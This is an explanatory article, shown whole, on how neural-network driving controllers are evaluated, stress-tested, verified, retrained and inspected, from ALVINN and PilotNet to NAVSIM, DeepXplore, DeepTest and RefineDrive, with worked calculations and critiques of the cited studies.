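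The researchers constructed this worst case, so it doesn't show that an ordinary lane follower behaves this way. They also found that controllers which refine random noise into an action did better than plain behaviour cloning, and that committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed getting that spread by disturbing the expert's commands during some demonstrations and recording the corrections. They also analysed committing to several actions at once, but their guarantee for that method requires a machine that settles without control. A car doesn't drift back to the centre of its lane on its own, so disturbed demonstrations, which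 are similar to Pomerleau's shifted copies, look more useful for steering.

Sometimes a network can't copy the expert in every situation, however much data it has. For example, ALVINN's 960-pixel input left out much of what its driver could see. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner must then make some mistakes, and that it has to act in the world to find out which ones are harmful. A test on recorded data can't show this difference because it counts all mistakes equally.

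### What happened when researchers compared the two tests

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well recorded-data scores predict driving in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained a varied set of steering networks on data from 80 hours of driving by an automated expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each network then made 25 trips through simulated towns. A network's error on recorded images correlated only weakly with its success at driving, and two networks with the same error could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

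Good scores on recorded driving miss failures on the road partly because average error doesn't reflect the order in which errors occur. Suppose two controllers each drive a car at 10 metres per second, and their steering is always wrong by the curvature of an arc with a 1,000-metre radius. One always errs to the right and is 1.25 metres off course after five seconds. The other alternates between right and left every tenth of a second and is about 2.5 centimetres off course after the same time. Both have the same average error on recorded data, whether the test uses absolute or squared error.

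Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried measures that add up signed errors over several steps before averaging, and others that ignore small errors. The best of these had a correlation with driving performance more than 60 per cent higher than that of squared error. Testing on images from side cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right, also helped. These images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course, so they cover a few of the situations missing from the forward camera's images.

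*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether tests on recorded data and closed-loop tests, in which the network drives, reveal the same failures. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues extended that work in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) and found that recorded-data tests of steering networks missed many of the safety violations that appeared in closed-loop tests. But large errors on recorded data always led to severe violations when the network drove.

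So in their experiments, only bad results were informative. Codevilla and colleagues found that a network with a fairly high error may still drive well. This doesn't necessarily contradict those experiments, because Codevilla and colleagues were describing an average over many images, and a high average can consist of small, harmless errors. An engineer looking for faults should probably examine the largest errors one by one before comparing averages.

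### Good scores without a camera

A planner is the network, or part of a network, that chooses a car's path. By 2023 many researchers were testing planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. They often scored a planner by its L2 error, the distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's past path, speed and similar readings but no data from its cameras or laser scanners. It performed about as well as planners that used those sensors and reduced the average L2 error by about 20 per cent.

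A car's recent motion predicts very well what a human driver will do next. A car travelling straight at 10 metres per second will usually have moved about 30 metres further along the road after three seconds. Exceptions, such as when a child steps into the road, are too rare to affect the average score much. A network that uses only recent motion and no cameras can therefore score well on recorded driving, but it would hit the first obstacle in its path if it drove the car.

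The result was mainly a criticism of the test, but *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports the same weakness in planners with cameras. When these planners received the car's speed, acceleration and heading, they based the planned path largely on those readings and made less use of their sensors. This resembles ALVINN's reliance on grass, a kind of fault that researchers call causal confusion, and it raised their nuScenes scores.

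### How far the scores agree in 2026

Newer recorded-data tests try to score the quality of the driving instead of its distance from the human's path. NAVSIM, one of the most widely used, takes a planned path of four seconds and calculates what would have happened if the car had followed it while everyone else moved as they did in the recording. Its basic score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12.

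NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms are the time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP).

The usual closed-loop test is Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation. A planner that finishes a route but hits one vehicle gets 100 × 0.60 = 60, and running a red light as well lowers the score to 42.

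Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners scored on both kinds of test. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90 across eight planners. For L2 error and driving score, they report −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 would be ideal because a lower error is better. Recalculating the correlation from the seven pairs of numbers they print gives about −0.14, which makes L2 error look even less useful.

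The agreement with NAVSIM is a real improvement, but the comparison covers only eight planners, which differ in their cameras, networks and training data. One of them, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalises a car for driving too slowly. This explanation does not fit well with their own data. By their description, the version of the driving score used in this comparison does not penalise slow driving and allows extra time. SafeDrive also had a higher progress score than both of the planners that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive. Chance may explain some of the drop, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, but those two planners led SafeDrive by 7 and 9 points.

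NAVSIM misses some faults because its other road users can't react to the planner. If a planner cuts in front of another car, that car continues on its recorded path, and the manoeuvre may look safe. In a closed-loop test, the other driver might brake or swerve. NAVSIM's four-second simulations are also too short for some small faults to matter. A planner that is slightly slow scores only a little lower on NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and then fall further behind.

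Scores on recorded data and in closed-loop tests agree better when the networks being compared are similar. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo study which found that, within one family of networks, error on recorded data and failures in closed-loop tests fell together predictably as training increased. This relationship did not hold between families. Developers can therefore trust recorded data more when comparing versions of one design than when comparing different designs.

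Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, made a comparison like that of Codevilla's team, using 36 longer routes and more kinds of violation, and found even weaker correlations between scores on recordings and actual driving. They partly blamed the recordings, because almost nothing happens in most of them. To improve the score, they gave errors more weight where the network was uncertain, which they judged by switching off random parts of it and measuring how much its answers varied. This raised the correlation with driving by 13 per cent over earlier measures, and by more in tests with a radio-controlled car on a real path. They also tuned how the new score combined several measures of error, so some of the gain may not carry over to other planners.

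Current practice is to test both on recorded data and in closed loop, and to give the closed-loop result more weight. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for improving a driving network after initial training, treats recorded-data scores as "auxiliary indicators". Such training aims to improve how the car handles the results of its own actions, which recorded data can't measure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react. Recordings are still useful because they show real streets, whereas a closed-loop result depends partly on the simulator. PilotNet's team found that its simulator's scores could mislead.

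Closed-loop scores can also inherit problems from recorded-data tests. Bench2Drive grades comfort with thresholds like those NAVSIM uses, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether these thresholds are still valid when the planner controls the car. For instance, a car that has stopped and can't get going again can score well on comfort because it never brakes hard.

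## How do engineers search for failures before the car meets them?

Recorded driving contains few dangerous moments because a competent human was usually at the wheel. To test how a controller handles such moments, engineers have to create them by altering pictures or changing events in a simulator. They also need a way to tell whether the controller's response is wrong. For a recorded picture, they can check what the driver did, but if software has darkened the picture, there is no record of how a driver responded to the darker scene.

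### Comparing several networks on the same picture

If two networks steer left and a third steers right on the same bend, an engineer can tell that at least one is wrong, even without knowing which way the road goes. Programmers have long tested compilers this way, a method called differential testing. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks, including three versions of DAVE-2, NVIDIA's 2016 steering network. All three versions did very well on ordinary test images, with mean squared errors between 0.0004 and 0.0009.

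The DeepXplore program starts with a picture on which the networks agree and changes it until they disagree:

1. It picks one network at random, and one hidden unit that no earlier test has activated.
2. It calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each pixel would affect the networks' outputs and that hidden unit.
3. It limits the change to something a camera might record. It can brighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle, or add black specks that imitate dirt on the lens.
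4. It changes the picture in the direction the gradient indicates, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the chosen network's answer differs from the others.

The quantity it tries to increase is

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x).

Here x is the picture, c is the answer all the networks gave at first, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to that answer. The sum covers every network except the chosen one, j. The last term is the activity of the hidden unit. For the driving networks, λ₁ was 1 and λ₂ was 0.1, so the program gave most weight to making the networks disagree.

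From 2,000 starting pictures, DeepXplore produced 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three driving networks. It found the first in about half a second. In one case, a network correctly turned left on the original picture but turned right, towards a guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

Differential testing can't reveal a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues trained their three driving networks on the same recordings, though they thought shared mistakes were unlikely to matter much because developers usually build and train their networks independently. Three ALVINNs trained on the same two miles of highway would probably all have steered by the grass, so differential testing might have missed the failure at the bridge.

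The same weakness affects repair. DeepXplore can label a new picture with the majority's answer and add it to the training data without hand labeling. But if most of the networks share a fault, training on that label will spread the fault to the rest. In a test on handwritten digits, adding 100 such pictures improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding the same number of random pictures or adversarial ones, which have small changes designed to cause a mistake.

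### Checking that rain and fog leave the steering alone

Engineers can also test a single network by comparing its outputs for two versions of the same picture. For example, adding rain to a picture should barely change the steering, because rain doesn't move the road. This method, called metamorphic testing, checks a relation between two outputs when the correct output is unknown.

Suppose engineers accept any steering angle within 1.5 degrees of the correct one. Two acceptable angles for the same road can then differ by at most 3 degrees. If a network steers 2 degrees left on a clear picture and 1 degree left when software darkens it, the difference is 1 degree and the network passes. When software adds fog, the network steers 4 degrees right, a difference of 6 degrees. At least one of those two angles must be wrong, although the engineers don't know the correct one. The test misses a network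 that makes the same error on every version, such as steering 10 degrees left on a straight road.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used a slightly different rule. They compared the network's answer on the altered picture with the human driver's steering on the original. They counted an error when

(driver's angle − network's angle on the altered picture)² > λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. This does use a known answer, but nobody has to supply a new one for each altered picture. Pomerleau made the same assumption when he painted false objects into ALVINN's training images and kept the driver's steering as the label.

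DeepTest can also search for pictures that activate new hidden units. It applies two randomly chosen changes to a picture, such as a blur and a small rotation. If the result activates units that no earlier picture activated, DeepTest keeps it and tries those kinds of change again. In part of a network called Chauffeur, 254 pictures made this way activated 88 per cent of the units, while 7,000 made without the search activated 75 per cent.

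Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. With λ set to 5, they counted 6,339 errors:

| Change to the picture | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes, such as brightness or blur | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations found by the search | 89 | 65 | 666 |

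### How many faults are behind six thousand errors?

The total depends heavily on the tolerance, λ. For simple changes, Tian and colleagues counted 23,391 errors with λ at 1, 330 with λ at 5 and only 3 with λ at 10. Even λ = 5 was lenient. Steering ran from −1 to +1, where 1 meant 25 degrees, and they give Rambo's mean squared error as 0.05. Taken at face value, this means that Rambo's answer had to differ from the driver's by more than √(5 × 0.05) = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees, to count as an error. The researchers checked the errors by eye and judged only 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms.

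A large number of errors can come from very few faults. Rambo's 4,112 errors in fog make up 65 per cent of the total, and one weakness may explain most of them. Rambo steers by the differences between successive pictures, which fog would make fainter. Pei and colleagues pointed out that tiny changes to one failing picture can produce many failures with the same root cause. An engineer would learn more from a few failures of different kinds than from thousands of the same kind.

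Another objection is that the pictures may be unrealistic. Tian and colleagues made their rain and fog with Photoshop filters and acknowledged that real weather might look different. If a network fails only on artificial fog, fixing that failure won't make the car safer. It helps to limit the changes to plausible ones, as DeepXplore does. DeepRoad, a later tool, uses a generative network to redraw a road scene in rain or snow.

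Some changes that look harmless can also require different steering. DeepTest assumed that small sideways shifts of a picture should barely affect the steering, but Pomerleau had to calculate a new steering direction for every shifted copy, because a shifted view means the car is in a different place. DeepTest removed the worst cases by leaving out any kind of change that substantially raised a network's average error, but shifts still account for 56 of the 330 errors from simple changes.

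Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch after adding two-thirds of the altered rain and fog pictures to its training data. Its error on the remaining third fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and its error on clear pictures fell slightly too. The result doesn't show how well Epoch would steer in real fog, because the same software made the fog in both the training and test pictures. The researchers also split the pictures at random, so many test pictures probably had near-identical neighbours from the same video in the training data.

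### Does activating more of the network find more faults?

DeepXplore and DeepTest are both designed to activate as many hidden units as possible. To measure this, Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose activity exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test picture. They modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks because almost any picture makes all the code run. Ten random road pictures were enough to run every line of the driving networks' code, but they activated less than 4 per cent of the units above a threshold of 0.75.

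The early evidence for aiming for coverage was thin, though the approach is appealing because a fault in a part of the network that no test activates would go unnoticed. Pei and colleagues reported that it made DeepXplore's pictures more diverse, but they measured diversity by how much each picture's pixels had changed from the original, and two very different pictures can expose the same fault. Tian and colleagues found that coverage was related to steering angle, but the correlation was only about −0.1 for two of their three networks and 0.78 for the third.

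Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for making adversarial pictures, added a term that activated more hidden units, and produced 2,095 sets of test pictures for eight networks, two of which were versions of DAVE-2. Of 64 comparisons, only 2 showed a strong positive link between neuron coverage and the share of pictures that caused errors, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural pictures.

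The early tools found many errors, which *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes mainly to the search for errors itself rather than to coverage. That fits DeepXplore, which follows the gradient towards a disagreement whether or not it also tries to raise coverage. In three trials on handwritten digits, it found more disagreements without the coverage term than with it (in one, 871 compared with 776).

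*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven tests find fewer defects than tests that follow the gradient towards an error. But retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. The two methods therefore seem to find partly different defects, which is a reason to use both.

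Researchers have since proposed many other measures, but these have problems of their own. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023 based on how widely the units' activities vary. If a unit's activity is +10 in one test and −10 in another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activities of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing can reduce coverage. The designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest.

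Kim and colleagues also argued that a test set's coverage differs from its ability to reveal faults. A set of rare, difficult cases may expose many faults while covering little of a network's ordinary behaviour. They recommended judging coverage measures by whether these measures lead testers to real faults, such as programming mistakes, but noted that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of such faults. Work on coverage continues, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends it to language models. For a steering network, high neuron coverage is weak evidence that testing has been thorough.

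### Searching a simulator for a crash

A wrong answer on one picture may not lead to a crash, because the controller might correct itself on the next. To find crashes, engineers can search through whole simulated drives. Random trials take too long, since a reasonably good controller rarely crashes. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) instead let a search program control everything in the simulator that would normally be random. The program looks for the most likely series of events that ends in a crash.

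In their experiment, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each time step the search program chose how one or two pedestrians sped up, slowed down or turned, and how much error to add to the car's sensor readings. It then received a reward:

- 0 if the car hit a pedestrian, which ended the drive.
- −log(1 + M) for each step without a crash, where M measures how far the program's choices were from ordinary behaviour.
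- −10,000 − 1,000 × distance if time ran out without a crash, where distance is the final gap between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The large final penalty makes any crash score better than none, and the distance term lets the program measure whether it is getting closer to one. The small penalties for each step favour crashes that need little unusual behaviour.

These penalties are only a rough stand-in for probability. Koren and colleagues modelled the pedestrians' actions and the sensor errors with bell curves, for which the penalty should grow as M²/2. One extreme step with M = 10 would then have a penalty of 50, and ten mildly unusual steps with M = 1 would have a total penalty of 5. With −log(1 + M), the penalty is 2.4 for the extreme step and 6.9 for the ten mild ones. The search can therefore rank a sudden lunge above a gradual drift, even when the drift is much more likely.

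The search found crashes from all three starting arrangements. It exploited a rule that made the car ignore any pedestrian not yet in the road, which left the car little time to react to a person moving quickly off the kerb. Koren and colleagues already knew about this weakness, and the car followed hand-written rules, so the experiment tested the search method rather than a neural network. But the method needs no access to a controller's internals, so engineers can also apply it to a learned one.

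Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, pointed out two problems with the search. It often finds crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and it tends to find the same kind of crash repeatedly.

To deal with unavoidable crashes, Corso and colleagues used the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. These define a minimum safe distance based on the speeds and braking abilities of those involved, and state how each must respond once the gap is too small. The new reward counted a crash only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set fraction of the drive. They then sampled 1,000 drives from each version of the search. The car was blameless in most of the crashes found with the original reward, but with the new one it had broken the rules in every crash,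 and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

The engineers added a reward for crashes whose paths differed from those in earlier crashes, so that the search wouldn't keep finding the same failure. This reward measures the distance between paths, so it doesn't show whether two crashes have different causes. For example, if a car brakes late for people on both the left and the right, that one fault produces crashes with two very different paths.

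Finding a crash also doesn't show how often it would happen. Engineers can estimate that rate with importance sampling, one of the methods covered in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). They make a rare event more common in the simulator, then give each resulting crash less weight to compensate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 10,000 real crossings and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. Each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 50 crashes occur in 10,000 simulated crossings, the estimated real rate is 50 × 0.001/10,000, or 5 per million. This estimate will be wrong if the figure for how often pedestrians step out is wrong.

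### What formal verification can prove

A controller that passes many tests may still fail the next one. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined range. For a network as small as ALVINN, a simple proof is possible by hand. If each of 60 pixels in the upper left corner has a weight of at most 0.002 in magnitude in a hidden unit, and pixels range from −1 to +1, then together they add between −0.12 and +0.12 to the unit's total. The tanh function never changes faster than its input, so a guardrail, truck or any other object in that corner can change the unit's activity by at most 0.24, provided the other pixels stay the same. In ALVINN they might not, because its software rescaled the whole image when a bright object appeared.

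Larger networks need a computer search. In many of them, each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum or zero, whichever is greater. Once the search fixes which units are at zero, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Reluplex, a tool that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, rules out most combinations without examining them one by one. They used it on prototype networks, each with about 300 hidden units, for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

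R&D World's *Researchers Unveil Tool to Debug 'Black Box' Deep Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports that such proofs complement DeepXplore by offering strong guarantees for small networks, but take a lot of computing time. Barrett told the magazine that testing "can never guarantee that all the bugs have been found". At the time, Pei and colleagues judged that no verification method could handle useful safety properties of full-sized networks.

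Camera-based controllers are hard to verify because of their input as well as their size. The aircraft networks receive a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers can state exactly what "near and approaching from the left" means. But nobody can write down the set of all pixel images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers can still prove that small changes to one particular picture won't alter the steering much, but such proofs don't cover most of what a driver will meet.

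### RefineDrive: from failures to retraining

Once a search has found failures, engineers still have to correct the controller. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system that finds a controller's failures, describes them, chooses corrections and retrains the controller. The controller is a vision-language-action model with 4 billion parameters, a language model adapted to take in camera images and produce driving commands. It predicts eight positions, half a second apart, from the front camera's image and the car's recent motion.

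To find failures, Sun and colleagues ran the model on its training scenes and passed each predicted path to NAVSIM, the recorded-data test that simulates four seconds of driving. They kept every path that left the drivable area or caused a collision that was the car's fault. The model had made these mistakes itself, unlike the artificial failures used in some earlier systems.

RefineDrive diagnoses each failure from the simulator's record of where everything was. Other recent methods ask a large language model to explain the failure, but such explanations can be wrong and hard to check. For a collision, RefineDrive's diagnosis gives the time of the first impact, the kind of object the car hit, where the object was relative to the car and where it appears in the camera image. RefineDrive discards the example if software can't locate the object in the image, so that the model doesn't learn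 to report objects that aren't visible. For a path that leaves the road, the diagnosis gives the time and the side.

The correction should fix the mistake and leave the rest of the path alone. RefineDrive searches a store of human paths from all the training scenes rather than copying the human driver's path in the same scene, which may be a poor guide. If the model clips a kerb while overtaking a bus and the human waited behind it, copying the human would teach the model not to overtake. RefineDrive sorts the stored paths into groups with similar motion, starts with the group that best matches the failed path, and tries its paths in order of similarity. The simulator checks each candidate, because a path that was safe in its original scene might cause a crash in this one. The first to avoid collisions, stay on the road and keep a safe time gap becomes the correction. If the group contains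 none, the search moves to the next most similar group, and it may end without finding a correction.

Retraining has two stages. First, the model receives the scene and its failed path, and learns to produce the diagnosis followed by the correction. Sun and colleagues had 32,650 such examples. This is only an exercise for training, and on the road the model predicts a path directly, without a separate step for checking or repairing it. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model proposes several paths for each scene, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

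R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)S + 0.25FP.

F is 1 if a path passes all three safety checks and 0 if it fails any. S ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the path keeps larger safety margins or when violations come later. P measures progress along the route. An unsafe path scores at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so progress can never make up for a crash. Among safe paths, a higher P can offset a lower S. For example, a path with S = 0.8 and P = 0.5 scores 2.525, the same as one with S = 0.6 and P = 0.9.

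Sun and colleagues tested each version on separate NAVSIM scenes, with these results out of 100:

| Training | Avoiding collisions | Staying on drivable ground | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
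| Corrections, then reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Reinforcement learning alone, without the corrections, added 3.5 points, which was most of the overall gain. But it also made the model worse at avoiding collisions than the original model, even though the reward prioritized safety. Training on the corrections first prevented this but lowered the progress score by 1.6 points. The full system's largest improvement over the original model was in progress, which rose 6.1 points. Its largest safety gain was 2.4 points for staying on drivable ground, and its collision score barely changed.

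The choice of reward also mattered. When Sun and colleagues used NAVSIM's overall score as the reward after the same training on corrections, progress again reached 87.2, but the collision score fell to 98.2 and the time-to-collision score fell to 94.9.

The evidence that small corrections are better than copying the human is weaker. Before reinforcement learning, small corrections led to an overall score of 88.6, compared with 88.2 for the human's own paths and 88.3 for small corrections without the diagnosis. The human paths themselves scored slightly higher as driving, so the advantage didn't come from better examples. But the differences in overall score are small, and Sun and colleagues give only one result for each version, without showing how much it would vary between training runs. After reinforcement learning, the gap between small corrections and human paths shrank to 0.1, although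 small corrections still gave better safety scores and less progress.

On a newer set of NAVSIM measures, RefineDrive scored 89.4, just below the 89.7 of a larger model called DriveFine. It scored 94.4 for lane keeping, compared with DriveFine's 97.7. This may be partly because the reward doesn't include lane keeping. Sun and colleagues don't give the original model's lane-keeping score, so it is unclear whether retraining lowered it.

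RefineDrive used NAVSIM to find the failures, check the corrections, supply the reward and grade the result, so any flaw in how NAVSIM measures safe driving would affect all four steps. The other road users in NAVSIM also don't react to the car. Like DAgger, RefineDrive trains a controller on its own mistakes, but each attempt starts from a position that a human driver reached and lasts only four seconds, so the controller gets little practice at recovering from errors that build up over a longer drive. Sun and colleagues report no closed-loop test.

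RefineDrive's diagnosis also covers only what happened outside the network. Suppose the diagnosis is that the car would have hit a cyclist on the right after 2.5 seconds. The network may have missed the cyclist, misjudged their speed, or steered by something irrelevant in the picture, as ALVINN did with the grass. The correction would be the same in each case, and an engineer would still not know which fault to look for in other scenes.

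## What can be learned by looking inside the network?

Engineers have to examine what happens between the camera image and the steering command to find out whether a network missed a cyclist or misjudged the cyclist's speed. Pomerleau could start with ALVINN's weights because the network had only four hidden units. He generally examined them using weight diagrams like those that revealed the patch of grass.

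### Pictures of ALVINN's weights

A full weight diagram shows a hidden unit's input weights as a grid and its weights to the steering directions as a row of 30 squares. If the positive weights in the grid form a road shape on the left, and those in the row are at the left end, the unit detects a road on the left and favours a left turn.

Pomerleau found a unit like this in a network trained on roads of a fixed width, but its behaviour was more complicated. Some weights in the middle of the road shape were negative, so the unit relied more on the road's borders than on its surface. It also responded slightly to a road just right of centre, and weakly favoured a slight right turn. Another unit clearly detected two road positions, one slightly left and one slightly right of centre, and favoured both of the matching turns. Its output alone could not determine which turn was correct, so the steering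 direction depended on the other units. On fixed-width roads, most hidden units learned to detect one to three road positions.

When the width of the road varied, the network developed edge detectors instead. In one unit, the weights changed abruptly from positive to negative along a diagonal where the road's left edge would be. The weights on the road side were negative, so the unit responded to roads darker than their surroundings. Because the road could be narrow or wide, the left edge alone didn't determine the correct direction, so the unit supported a broad range of directions. Units that detected the right edge narrowed the range.

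These units were easier to interpret than most. Even the edge detector had large weights in the far right column that Pomerleau could not explain, and the weights of a more typical unit formed no recognisable shape. A diagram of one unit also can't show how that unit works with the other three.

### Sensitivity analysis

Pomerleau's second method, hidden-unit sensitivity analysis, came from neuroscience. Researchers who study vision show an animal many patterns and record which ones make a particular neuron respond. In an artificial network, an engineer can also measure what effect the response has. Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993) presented the method in a conference paper, *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*. It works as follows:

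1. Give the network an image with the road at a chosen position and angle, and record the hidden unit's activity.
2. Find the output unit for the correct steering direction in that image, and look up the weight from the hidden unit to that output unit.
3. Multiply the activity by the weight. The product is the hidden unit's contribution to the correct answer.
4. Repeat this for the whole range of positions and angles, and plot the products as a surface.

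In symbols, the contribution for a road at position p and angle θ is

h(p, θ) × v(p, θ),

where h is the hidden unit's activity and v is its weight to the correct output unit.

Pomerleau applied this to a unit whose weights were hard to interpret. It had positive activity for roads on the left and positive weights to the left-turn outputs, so it helped with left turns. Its weights to the straight-ahead outputs were negative, which looked harmful. But its activity was also negative when the road was straight ahead. If the activity was −0.8 and the weight −0.5, for example, the contribution was

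(−0.8) × (−0.5) = +0.4,

and the unit helped the van go straight. This is possible because activity in ALVINN ranges from −1 to +1. If it had ranged from 0 to 1, the same weight could only have held the straight-ahead output back or left it alone.

The method also solved a puzzle about a whole network. Pomerleau plotted all four units of a network trained on a single-lane road and found that the first and third raised the correct output, while the second and fourth lowered it for nearly every road position. Training should have removed this effect, because it reduces weights that raise the error. The second unit's activity did not help explain the effect, since the unit responded to a wide range of roads.

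The explanation was that a network must also keep the wrong outputs low. Pomerleau repeated the analysis for an output unit 15 places away from the correct one. For that output, the second and fourth units were essential, especially on shallow turns, which the other two handled poorly. With all four contributions added together, its activity stayed close to −1 for every road. He checked only one wrong output per road, so the others may have behaved differently.

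### The network that never saw a left turn

Pomerleau then trained a network on a stretch of road with straight sections and right turns but no left turns. He left out the shifted copies of images, which would have supplied the missing views. The problem was not obvious in the weight diagram, but it was visible in the surface for the correct output unit, where the unit's activity was strongly negative wherever a left turn was needed. A network trained on a road with no turns in either direction failed on sharp turns both ways, and again the fault was hard to see in the weights.

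Pomerleau created both faults by choosing the training roads, so he knew what to look for. The surface that exposed the missing left turns shows the activity of an output unit, so an engineer could draw it without examining any hidden units. The systematic coverage of road positions and angles exposed the fault. Looking inside the network also shows how much each hidden unit contributes to the bad output.

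Sensitivity analysis needs an input that engineers can vary smoothly along known dimensions. For steering, the obvious dimensions are road position and angle. Pomerleau thought speech and handwriting would be harder, because a network must often ignore where a feature is and respond to how features are arranged. He suggested first grouping inputs that produce similar hidden activity. If the letters b, d and h fell into one group and g, p and q into another, the network might be responding to the height of the ink. An engineer could then vary that height and measure the response.

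Faults along dimensions that aren't varied stay hidden. When a highway image is shifted, the grass moves with the lane, so a surface drawn from shifted copies could have looked perfect even for the network that swerved at the bridge. To expose that fault, Pomerleau would have had to vary the brightness of the roadside, so he would already have needed to suspect that the roadside mattered.

### How PilotNet's saliency map works

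PilotNet was too large for anyone to inspect weight by weight, so NVIDIA's engineers used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image estimated to matter most to the network's output. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes their method, which they developed as a debugging tool that had to run while the car was driving. It produced a map in 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics chip, compared with 24.6 milliseconds for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established alternative.

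The method uses feature maps, the grids of activity that each convolutional layer produces. Maps near the input are detailed but respond to much that has nothing to do with steering. Maps deep in the network are coarse but, the engineers reasoned, keep mostly what matters. VisualBackProp combines the two:

1. It averages all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. It enlarges the deepest averaged map to the size of the one before it.
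3. It multiplies the two maps, position by position.
4. It enlarges the result, multiplies it by the next map towards the input, and continues until it reaches the size of the camera image.
5. It rescales the final values to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the deepest map has two positions, with activities of 0 and 3. It becomes 0, 0, 3, 3 when enlarged to four positions. If the map before it has activities of 5, 1, 2, 0, multiplying the two maps position by position gives 0, 0, 6, 0. The strongest early activity, 5, disappears because the deeper map is 0 at that position.

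In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) report that on a real road with lane lines, the maps marked the lines and the bases of other cars but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. On a street without lane lines, the maps marked the cars parked along the edge. They also marked a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the engineers knew, the training data contained no such vehicle.

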